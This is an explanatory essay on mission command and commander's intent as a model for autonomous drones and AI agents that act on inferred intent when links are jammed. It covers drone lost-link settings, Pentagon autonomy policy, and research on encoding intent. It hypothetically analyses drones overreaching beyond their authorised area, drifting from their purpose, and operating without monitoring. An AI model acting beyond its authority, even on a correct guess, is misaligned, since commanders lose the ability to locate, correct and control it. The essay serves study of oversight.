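# Commander's intent and mission command as a model for autonomous AI that acts on inferred intent

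## What mission command and commander's intent mean, and how AI came into the comparison

In mission command, superiors say what they want to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. Most Western armed forces aspire to it because the officer who gave an order often cannot see what a subordinate at the front sees, and the subordinate often cannot ask. The enemy may be jamming the radio, hills may block the signal, or any transmission may give the unit away. Soldiers call these conditions denied communications. Armies expect the subordinate to carry on regardless, guided by the commander's intent. This is a short statement of the operation's purpose and its desired end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over.

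Armed forces now hope that drones and other machines that can choose their own actions will behave the same way, since an enemy can jam a drone's link as easily as a radio. Companies that build AI agents (software that plans and acts with tools on a user's behalf) face a similar problem when the user is unavailable.

### From Prussia to the current manuals

Commanders worked this way before it had a name. At Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson expected trouble with his signals, so he explained his aims to his captains before the battle and left them free to engage as they saw fit if they could not see the flagship. In *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, Irion and Callison, then captains in the U.S. Marine Corps, conclude from this that the more likely a force is to lose its communications, the clearer its commander must make the intent. They credit Nelson's method with the victory, though a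 single battle is not enough evidence to tell how much the method contributed.

The doctrine itself is Prussian. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, the reformers who rebuilt it wanted a way to command large armies spread over wide battlefields. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's governing manual, traces the doctrine to their realisation that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, though it misdates Jena to 1809. The German name is Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission-type tactics".

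Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, gave two arguments for mission command. The first was that no plan reaches with any certainty past the first meeting with the enemy's main force, because every major encounter creates a new situation and the commanders present have to decide on the spot. The second was that a commander who keeps intervening gains very little, because he takes over other people's work, makes them less effective and ends up with more tasks than one person can do. Moltke therefore wanted orders to state the main objective and the specific missions but leave out the tactical detail. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888, after the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870. Fast communications weaken his first argument, since a headquarters with live video can replan as it goes. But they don't help an overloaded commander,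 which helps to explain why armies with satellites still teach mission command.

American officers took the idea from the Germans. According to Patterson's *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 study of the U.S. Army's manuals, General William T. Sherman toured Europe in 1871–72 to look at the victorious Prussian system, and Emory Upton followed in 1876. Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, then based the five-paragraph field order, which the Army still uses, on a German model. When the Army published its first formal doctrine in 1905, the second paragraph of that order was titled "Intentions of the Commanding Officer".

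Deciding how far down the chain of command to share the commander's intentions was harder. German commanders told only those who needed to know, partly for secrecy and partly because they feared that too much knowledge would distract subordinates when the plan changed. Swift himself wrote in 1906 that only the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions, which is close to the opposite of today's rule.

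Mission command regained favour in the United States after Iraq and Afghanistan, where, according to Jensen and Kwon's *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), centralised control could not keep pace with the fighting. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a white paper on it in 2012, and new manuals followed. The Army's 2012 manual used "mission command" for a philosophy, a system and a staff function, which confused people, and the edition of 31 July 2019 restored the older phrase "command and control" for the general activity. That edition appears to remain in force, since USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (unofficial draft, March 2026) still lists it.

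The British Army made mission command formal doctrine at the end of the 1980s. NATO's definition, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, requires "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The article reports that observers credited Ukraine's early tactical superiority over Russia to mission command, and contrasts mission command with Russia's rigid, centralised style. Those observers were judging from outside during a war, and the two armies differed in many other ways.

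### What a mission order contains

A mission order is an ordinary order written to emphasize the result and specify as little as possible about the method. The example below shows its parts and will serve for the whole comparison.

A brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, has to withdraw during the night. Its group of unarmed reconnaissance drones has orders to watch a bridge until 0600 so that the enemy does not surprise the brigade as it withdraws. The task is to watch the bridge, and the purpose is to prevent a surprise. The end state, which is not stated in the order, is that the brigade has withdrawn without being surprised. The order also contains control measures, which are explicit limits on what the subordinate may do. Here they are an assigned area to stay inside and a time at which the task ends. Other control measures include phase lines (lines on the map that commanders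 use to coordinate movement) and lists of actions that need approval first.

Commanders set latitude, the range of actions a subordinate may choose from without asking, by imposing more or fewer limits depending on the job. In an air assault, the U.S. Army wants precise timing for the flight and landing, because many units must coordinate within minutes, but much less detail for the ground fight that follows. It tells commanders to weigh the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, and how much they trust the subordinate.

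The intent should fit in a short paragraph, and the commander should write it personally and deliver it face to face where possible, so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British Fourteenth Army in Burma, recalled that others drafted all his operation orders and that he wrote only the paragraph on his intention. In American doctrine, this paragraph gives subordinates something to aim at when the plan fails and sets the limits within which they may act on their own. These two functions conflict, because a purpose such as "prevent a surprise" justifies many actions, and a subordinate who reads it broadly will find the limits broad too. An order therefore also includes constraints that need far less interpretation, such as the assigned area and the 0600 deadline.

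American doctrine also asks that each commander's intent fit within that of the commander two levels up (for a company, the brigade commander) and that soldiers two levels down be able to remember it. A subordinate who knows only the immediate superior's intent has nothing to reason from once events have overturned that superior's plan. One who also knows the next intent up can ask what the superior would now be trying to do for the larger force. Neighboring units may answer to different immediate commanders, and a shared purpose from above gives them a chance of making compatible choices without talking to each other. The higher intent matters in the bridge example because whoever wrote "watch the bridge" may consider the ford downstream another unit's concern, while the brigade commander sees it as one more place from which a surprise could come.

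An exchange of letters from the American Civil War illustrates the idea. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and do what damage he could to the enemy's war resources. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman and asked him to send it. Sherman sent his plan six days later and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or a third Union army. Grant's instruction to him had only implied this, but Sherman understood his own task as part of Grant's. Armies now call such a reply a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains, before acting, how they understand the order and plan to carry it out.

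### The seven principles

In the 2019 manual the U.S. Army rests mission command on seven principles:

- Competence: commanders, subordinates and teams can do their jobs, through training, education and experience.
- Mutual trust: superiors and subordinates are confident that they can rely on each other.
- Shared understanding: they see the situation, the problem and the purpose in much the same way.
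- Commander's intent: they have a clear statement of purpose and end state.
- Mission orders: commanders direct subordinates towards results and leave the method to them.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates act without new orders, within the intent, when the existing orders no longer fit the situation.
- Risk acceptance: commanders and subordinates take risks they have weighed, and avoid gambles.

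The 2012 edition listed six principles of mission command, and the later edition added competence. Competence matters for machines because Army commanders decide how much to delegate by assessing what their subordinates can do.

Disciplined initiative is the principle newcomers are most likely to misunderstand, because they may overlook the word "disciplined". Subordinates are to follow the order and keep to the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation. Then they adjust within the intent and report when they can. The Army requires initiative of subordinates who have no orders or whose orders no longer apply, and expects it when they lose contact with higher headquarters.

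Several of the principles also assume that the people involved have a history together. The Army says that soldiers build trust by training together, sharing hardship and watching each other's conduct, and that shared understanding begins with common schooling and a common professional language. It calls shared understanding perishable and warns commanders not to assume they have it. A written intent is short because the reader already knows most of what it leaves out.

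### How AI came into the comparison

Military writers have brought AI into mission command in two roles. Much of the recent work treats it as an aid to headquarters. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, studies how AI spreads the mental work of command across people, data and tools, so that staffs spend less time gathering information and more time interpreting it. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that software can condense large volumes of battlefield information without taking autonomy from frontline commanders. In both cases a human officer still receives and interprets the intent.

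In the other role, the machine is the subordinate. Mark McCallum made an early version of this comparison in 2019 on The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence site. He argued that autonomous systems would have to fit into forces that already fight by mission command, and so would need the trust it depends on. He doubted this trust would come easily. People let software recommend a film or order a pizza, he wrote, but when their lives or legal liability are at stake, they may prefer other people, with whom they share bonds and risks.

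AI safety researchers arrived at a similar problem from another direction. They borrow the terms "principal" and "agent" from economics, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal, which can be a person or an organization. In 2018, Paul Christiano, a well-known theorist in the field, proposed calling an AI system aligned with its principal when it is trying to do what the principal wants. On the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021, he called this property "intent alignment".

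Christiano's definition of alignment depends on the word "trying". He gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for his employer because he believes she likes them, when in fact she prefers oranges. The assistant has failed but is still aligned, because he was trying to get her what she wanted. Better information would make him a better assistant but no more aligned. The U.S. Army similarly separates motive from result when it asks commanders to stand behind the good-faith mistakes that subordinates make in training.

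Under this definition, Christiano expects an aligned system to try to find out what its principal wants, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. A drone that has lost its communications link cannot ask, so it must guess. Christiano also concedes that nobody has yet made "trying" precise for a machine. We cannot simply infer a system's motive from the objective its developers trained it on, just as we cannot infer that people aim to maximise their offspring because evolution selected them for it.

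### Three ways of failing

In the bridge example, the link to the drones fails at 0200, and at 0300 they detect the enemy massing at a ford outside their assigned area. When the link fails, unmanned aircraft in service commonly follow a preset lost-link behaviour, such as flying home. If these drones can instead reason about the purpose of their order and act on what they conclude, they can go wrong in three ways.

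The drones may misread the intent, trying to serve the principal's purpose while being wrong about what it is. Their software might treat the bridge itself as what matters, ignore the ford and keep filming an empty road until 0600. This is a failure of understanding, like the apples-for-oranges mistake. Such drones would still be aligned by Christiano's definition, but that would not protect the brigade.

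Overreach is harder to classify. An overreaching agent serves the purpose, or believes it does, by means or in places it was not authorised to use. The drones might follow the enemy at the ford out of their area and into airspace where friendly artillery may be firing. If the software wrongly concludes that the commander would waive the boundary, it has misunderstood him. If it concludes that he would refuse and sends the drones anyway, it is no longer trying to do what he wants, since he wants the boundary kept as well as the brigade warned. If it correctly concludes that he would approve, it has understood him and tried to serve him, but it has still acted without authority. Christiano's definition of intent alignment does not cover that last case. Armies do cover it, because a commander coordinating several units needs to know where each of them is, even when a unit has correctly guessed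 that he would approve its move.

Drift happens when an agent's actions gradually come to serve something other than the original purpose. A single night is a short time for drift to develop, but the drones might follow vehicles from the ford to an assembly area and then to a supply road, each move sensible given the last, until they are gathering intelligence that has nothing to do with the withdrawal. Any one of those steps may be a small failure of understanding. Once the new activity has replaced the original purpose, the failure is one of trying, because the drones no longer aim at what the brigade intended. Drift differs from acting on outdated intent, which the principal has changed or dropped without the agent knowing. If the brigade switches to another route at 0230 and the drones keep guarding the old one, they are still trying to carry out its intent but haven't received the change.

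Human subordinates fail in all these ways, and an experiment by the American officer Lawrence Shattuck found that even trained officers often misread intent. Would an AI that must act on inferred intent when cut off from its principal repeat these failures? Jensen and Kwon are hopeful. They think a soldier could give an autonomous swarm an objective, a purpose and some limits, provided that its algorithm has the same contextual reference points as the soldier. Dash Dalrymple doubts this in a 2024 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Mission Command* reading list, arguing that AI lacks human reasoning and so puts trust and disciplined initiative at risk. Other sceptics question whether a machine can be a subordinate at all.

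## What autonomous systems are told to do when the link is cut

The U.S. Army expects soldiers to use more judgement when they lose contact with headquarters. But when most unmanned aircraft lose the connection to their operator, the software carries out a response chosen before take-off, whatever the mission was for.

### Why links fail

An enemy can cut a link by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the drone's frequencies until its receiver can no longer pick out the operator's commands. Jamming gets easier as the drone flies farther from its operator, because in open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, the operator's signal is a quarter as strong, and the drone may also be flying straight towards the jammer. Links can also fail without enemy action, because most drone radios need a fairly clear line of sight, which hills, buildings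 and, at long range, the curve of the Earth can block. Sometimes a commander orders radio silence, because the enemy can locate a transmitter by its signal and shell the people using it.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Without it, they write, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course.

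Better-equipped aircraft have a preset lost-link behaviour. The ground station sends a signal at regular intervals, and if none arrives for a fixed period, the aircraft's software switches to this behaviour. If the signal comes back, the operator can usually take over again. The software detects only that the signal is missing, so jamming, a hill and deliberate silence all trigger the same response.

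### Four settings at the bridge

The brigade's drones lose their link at 0200, with four hours of their task left. An hour later the enemy is massing at the ford, outside the drones' assigned area. The drones' lost-link setting determines what they do for the brigade in those hours.

Drones on *hold* circle or hover in place and wait for the signal to return, until their batteries run low and they land or fly home. Over the bridge, this keeps the cameras pointed at the right place, but nobody receives the pictures, even if one happens to show the ford at 0300. If the jamming covers the bridge, waiting there also keeps the drones inside the jammed area.

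Under *return*, a drone climbs high enough to clear the terrain and flies to a stored position, usually its take-off point. It may regain the link on the way, once it leaves the jammed area. Nobody then watches the bridge, but the brigade's staff can see that the drones have come back early and can send a patrol instead. This setting is risky in a withdrawal, because the take-off point stored at dusk may be an empty field by 0200 and in enemy hands by 0400.

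With *continue*, the drones fly the rest of their programmed route without the link. They patrol the bridge until 0600 and only then return with four hours of footage, which would have been useful at 0300. If the brigade switches to another withdrawal route at 0230, the drones keep filming the old one, which is now empty. This setting most resembles obedience, and it produces the misread intent described earlier.

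The last setting, *finishing an engagement already approved*, applies only to armed aircraft. Suppose one drone carried a missile and its operator approved a strike on a vehicle at the bridge just before the link failed. The weapon would keep homing on that vehicle, as "fire and forget" missiles are designed to do. It would not attack the force at the ford, because nobody had approved an attack there. But if the operator realised a few seconds later that the vehicle belonged to the brigade's own rear guard, they could not call the strike off.

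All four settings work from a few inputs: how long the signal has been missing, where the aircraft is, how much power remains and, for an armed drone, which target the operator chose. These inputs do not include the reason for watching the bridge, which the planner considered when choosing the setting. A planner who thinks a gap in coverage would be the worst outcome will prefer hold or continue, and one who cannot risk losing the aircraft will prefer return. That judgement serves the brigade as long as the night goes roughly as the planner imagined, but the planner did not anticipate the ford.

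Presets are useful because everyone else can predict them. An artillery officer who knows that drones fly home at a certain height along a certain path when they lose their link can fire around them. Engineers can also test four behaviours far more thoroughly than open-ended reasoning about a commander's purpose. A drone that went to look at the ford on its own would be less predictable while nobody could contact it to find out where it was.

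### How jamming in Ukraine pushed autonomy on board

The war in Ukraine has made a broken link more damaging, because both armies now depend on drones for roughly 80 percent of their strike missions, according to Bondar and Mande. They report that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and that in October 2025 Russia used about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities. With so many drones in use, both sides want ones that survive jamming, but CSIS gives no figure for how many drones jamming brings down.

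The number of people needed for drone strikes is a second pressure towards autonomy. A single strike with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, typically takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. An army that wants to fly many more drones than its crews can handle will turn to software even where nobody is jamming.

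So far, software has mostly taken over parts of the flight. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande. Software can also steer the drone for the last stretch of an attack, where a jammer near the target is strongest. The pilot picks the target while the link still works, and the drone keeps flying at it after the link is lost. This is like the fourth setting on the bridge, but with better sensors. Both armies also get around jamming with drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio noise cannot affect, though the fibre somewhat reduces range and manoeuvrability.

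Bondar and Mande reserve "genuine" autonomy for a system that receives a goal, then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. They write that nobody has fielded this from end to end, though Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Later in the same paper, while urging the United States to hurry, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements do not fit together well, and the first is more careful. Even full autonomy in this sense would leave out part of mission command. A drone given the goal of destroying vehicles at a bridge can choose its method, but, like a drone following presets, it has no information about why the bridge matters. Giving it a purpose in plain language is a separate problem.

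### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, so it does not restrict which lost-link setting the brigade gives its unarmed reconnaissance drones. If one of the drones carries a missile, the directive applies to it.

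The general rule in US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the level can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that work without meaningful human control, objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

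Under the new Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in an annotated edition of the new one that the earlier rule limited only time, not geographic area. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both. He also notes that "sufficient confidence" is a softer standard than the old text's "ensure".

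The rule takes effect only when a weapon can no longer stay within its limits. If the link is down at that point, the weapon cannot get operator input, so its only option under the rule is to stop. A missile that can finish its attack within the permitted time and area needs no link, and losing contact does not by itself require it to do anything.

The word "intentions" has a narrower meaning in Directive 3000.09 than in mission command, where intent both guides and limits subordinates. The directive uses intent only to limit the harm a weapon may cause. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and "commander's intent". The Pentagon does not ask the weapon to work out what the commander would want in a new situation. People decide that beforehand when they set the time, the area and the kinds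 of target, and officials check before development that the design can respect such limits.

The 2023 text contains no rule for degraded or lost communications. It mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only in its glossary, in a list of things that can cause a weapon to fail. The Department of Defense's earlier edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the system would not select and engage targets that had not been "previously selected by an authorized human operator". In the bridge example, that rule would have kept an armed drone from attacking the force at the ford.

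The removal of the 2012 rule matters less than it may seem to, because developers needed senior approval before and normally still do. The rule was a condition for avoiding a special review, and a weapon that broke it could still go ahead if three senior officials approved. Under the 2023 text, a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and a weapon with such a mode normally needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can still waive the review for urgent military need, but Congress now requires notice of any waiver. Designers no longer have a plain instruction about the moment the link fails, and must work out what is required from a general rule about modes.

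The gap is wider for defensive weapons. Some autonomous weapons need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming missiles, drones or other equipment. In 2012 this exemption covered only sites and platforms with people on board, who, as Scharre observes, could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 edition also allows networked defence, in which the weapon is away from the people it protects and the operator relies on the link to stop it. If the link fails, the weapon loses the supervision that exempted it from review, and the directive has only its general rule on staying within time and area to cover that case.

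Human Rights Watch noticed a related change in wording. The 2012 text aimed to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", a phrase the new text omits. An official told campaigners that the department had cut it for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how "control" differed from "judgment". Control and judgment differ most when communications fail. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the hour, but has no control afterwards if the link is cut.

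### The order to rewrite the rules

President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to revise it and requires yearly reviews after that. The stated aim is the deliberate adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

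The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". The White House also wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system that troops rely on. In its introduction to an assessment of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations describes these contract provisions as largely a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. It also notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Respect for the chain of command thus covers the worry that a vendor might override a commander as well as the worry that a machine might do so.

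The memorandum also defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". It defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Monitoring and correction need a connection, so nobody can control the drones at the bridge while the link is down, however well engineers designed them to be controllable. Steerability can survive the loss of the link because developers and operators shape the system's behavior beforehand. In denied communications, the assurance the White House wants therefore has to come mostly from steerability and from what the memorandum calls robustness, the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions.

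Steerability resembles the intent alignment that Christiano describes, but it covers less. A system can pursue the objectives it was given and still act on outdated intent if the commander has since changed them. The definition does not cover the situation at the ford, where the objective no longer serves the purpose behind it.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By early December the Pentagon had not published an updated directive, and the January 2023 text still seems to be in force. A finished revision may exist, because the law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days but does not require that notice to be public. The Pentagon has been ordered to make weapons respect the chain of command, but it has not published a rule on how a weapon should do that when it cannot reach anyone in the chain.

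### In use and on paper

In a statement to Bloomberg News in June 2026, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was responding to Bloomberg's report, republished by NDTV, on a new edition of the military's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Senior officers approved the new edition in April without announcing it.

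According to Bloomberg, the document says that humans initiate actions today, and its new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use. The chapter on the future is a forecast and does not authorize any weapon to choose targets.

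However, official policy does not guarantee the practice that the Pentagon's statement describes. In a separate note on the dispute with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but not a human in the loop. A person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The Pentagon could therefore move to the arrangement in the new chapter without breaking the directive's general rule, though new autonomous weapons would still normally need senior approval. If the link were cut, human monitoring would also stop, and a system that had been acting on its own initiative under supervision would continue without it.

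Monitoring may be weak even while the connection holds. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to the Phoenix radio station KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but continuous monitoring is half of the White House's definition of controllability.

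The Pentagon is also building AI agents for headquarters, under a project called Agent Network. On the day of Bloomberg's report, it announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. By that description, the agents would advise the people who make the decisions. Bondar and Mande doubt that people will keep that role. They write that drone-command software can already assign targets and determine when to strike, and will soon do so without a human operator in the loop. That would make it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. They want the revised directive to cover both this software and the drones it commands.

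The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is further off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. She writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in the National Law Review, says instead that the president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, but that its special budget and buying powers may need legislation. For now, a small Pentagon office coordinates investment in unmanned systems.

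The Army has its own target of speeding up the fielding of autonomous reconnaissance, fires and resupply by fiscal year 2028, so machines with a job like the bridge drones' may reach units soon after the command opens. The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mainly to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Directive 3000.09 would still set the rules on time, area and operator input for the armed systems, but it does not cover the unarmed ones.

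## Turning a commander's purpose into an order a machine can use

The lost-link settings on the brigade's drones don't include the reason for watching the bridge. For software to use that reason, someone has to encode it. The commander's paragraph of intent is the obvious starting point, but it contains much less than the commander knows.

### What commanders write down

In the early 1990s Gary Klein, an American researcher on decision-making, and his colleagues examined 35 intent statements from US Army brigade and battalion exercises. Klein sorted their contents into seven kinds of information: the higher-level purpose of the mission, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, key decisions, constraints, and "anti-goals" (results the commander wants to avoid).

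Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome. Only eight gave the higher-level purpose, although the Army expects commanders to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the text dealt with the plan, which the order covers elsewhere. Klein thought the purpose might often be missing because nobody in the exercises played the division or corps above the brigade. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, suggests in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009) that commanders may not have bothered to give the context because soldiers with little latitude don't need to know it.

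Stewart compares Klein's findings with two surveys. When 76 members of the Australian forces rated the parts of an intent statement, purpose came third of eight. In Britain, 103 service members named the parts themselves, and purpose came fourth. Anti-goals, the outcomes to avoid, came last in the Australian ratings and were the rarest item in the American statements, while the British list had no equivalent. Stewart warns that the surveys recorded what officers think belongs in a statement, whereas Klein studied what officers wrote. British officers might also leave out the purpose when they are short of time. Still, purpose and anti-goals were the parts most often missing from the American statements, and a machine acting alone would particularly need both.

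### What stays unsaid

Two Canadian researchers, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, compare intent to an iceberg. The visible tip is what the commander states explicitly. The much larger part below it is implicit, and consists of personal, military and cultural expectations that the commander assumes the reader shares. At the bridge, nobody needs to tell a lieutenant that an enemy crossing at the ford is as dangerous as one crossing at the bridge, or that a warning at 0300 is worth more than a complete film at 0600.

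Machines do not share that background. In *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Holder (2017) reviewed studies of how soldiers convey intent and asked what a robot would need. He did not expect robots to be able to use much implicit knowledge soon, so people would have to write it out as rules. He warned that preparing the robot could take more work than the robot saves.

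Language models have since partly changed this. A model trained on large amounts of text may well connect an enemy at a ford with a threat to a withdrawal, without a specific rule for doing so. But it will still lack what this commander and this brigade have learned about each other. Holder raised the same doubt when he asked how much a machine could learn from reading doctrine, compared with living within it.

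### One answer or a boundary

Officers also disagree about what an intent statement is for. Stewart takes up a distinction that David Alberts and Richard Hayes drew between American and British approaches to command. In what they call a "problem solving" approach, the statement leads the subordinate to the solution the commander has in mind. In a "problem bounding" approach, it sets limits within which any solution is acceptable. Stewart finds some support for linking the first approach with the US Army and the second with the British, but he calls the evidence inconclusive and does not rank them. Steering everyone to one solution makes units easier to coordinate, while setting only limits leaves more room for initiative.

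Developers would train and judge a machine differently depending on whether they treat the commander's intent as a plan to match or a boundary to stay within. Suppose that at 0300 one drone flies to the edge of its assigned area and points its camera at the ford, and another flies back to the brigade with the pictures. The commander planned for neither action. A developer who scores the drones by how closely they match the commander's plan would mark both as errors. One who scores them against a boundary would accept both, but would first have to establish where the boundary is, including the parts the commander never wrote down.

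Commanders can make their purpose easier to translate into a machine's orders by stating priorities. Holder describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing a course of action with statements giving priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost. People who read the priorities agreed more about the intent and adapted better. Priorities are also easier to turn into numbers.

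### A list of goals and constraints

Software can take intent as a fixed list of goals, each with a weight, and constraints it must not break. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, tried to produce such lists automatically from ordinary writing. They used the board game Risk, in which players place armies on a map and fight over territory.

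The researchers recruited 230 people online and showed them maps on which two opponents had already placed their troops. Participants placed 14 troops of their own and then scored six goals from −100 to 100. A score of 100 for "maximize battles", for example, meant the player wanted to fight as often as possible. They also chose up to eight constraints by filling in templates, such as a continent that must have troops on it, and described their strategy in their own words. The researchers used the resulting 1,053 examples to train a small language model to recover the goals and constraints from the description and the troop placements.

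For the test, the researchers held back 30 examples and gave them to their model, to 114 new human readers and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They divided each goal's scale into five bands, and a reader had to pick the right one. The average results were:

| Reader | Goals correct (of 6) | Constraints correct (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |
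| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model beat the people but got fewer than half the goals right. Guessing at random among five bands would get 1.2 right on average. The people were online recruits with a short tutorial, so the result is weak evidence of how well staff officers who know their commander would do. ChatGPT's score is years out of date. The more useful finding is that the model, the recruits and ChatGPT all did better on constraints than on goals. Tambwekar and colleagues attribute the difficulty with goals to people using the scale differently, so that one player's 60 may be another's 90.

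The test was also easier than translating a real order would be. Participants wrote their descriptions after choosing from the templates, so they probably borrowed the templates' wording. The researchers did not have software play Risk from the translated lists, so the study does not show how much the errors would matter.

The bridge order could be put into the same format like this, with weights invented for illustration:

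| Kind | Entry | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the bridge in view | 100 |
| Goal | Detect enemy movement towards the brigade | 80 |
| Goal | Bring the drones back | 20 |
| Constraint | Stay inside the assigned area | Always |
| Constraint | Keep watching until | 0600 |

The limits translate well into instructions for a machine, because engineers can test whether the drones obey them, and an officer can read the whole list before take-off and correct a mistake.

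The list loses the words "so that", which tie the task to its purpose, so watching the bridge and detecting the enemy become separate goals. At 0300 the software would compare their weights and keep filming the bridge. An officer could reverse the weights, but the drones might then leave the bridge whenever something moved elsewhere. A designer could add a rule for enemy forces at a ford, but only after thinking of the ford, and the lost-link settings have the same weakness. A commander also cannot enter a wish that no template covers.

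### How much a robot has to work out

A list of this kind suits some jobs better than others. Holder's report includes a scale of seven types of intent behaviour for robots that take spoken orders, arranged roughly by how much the robot must interpret for itself:

| Type | Example | What the robot must work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | Go to a waypoint and watch | The exact path |
| 2. Ambiguous references | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and behind it from whose viewpoint |
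| 3. Performance conditions | Go there undetected | Who could see it, and from where |
| 4. Determining tasks | Search the buildings in an area for threats | What counts as a threat and where to look |
| 5. Adapting the assignment | Stop scouting to help a casualty | When another job has become more important |
| 6. Several humans | Support a whole team | Whose requests count, and which come first |
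| 7. No consistent human input | Work towards an end state alone | Which tasks would serve it, and at what risk |

Holder argues that only types 4 and above really test intent, because the simpler types leave the robot little to decide beyond its route. The drones' preset behaviours belong at the bottom of the scale. Noticing that the ford now matters more than the bridge is type 5, and doing so after the link has failed adds the demands of type 7.

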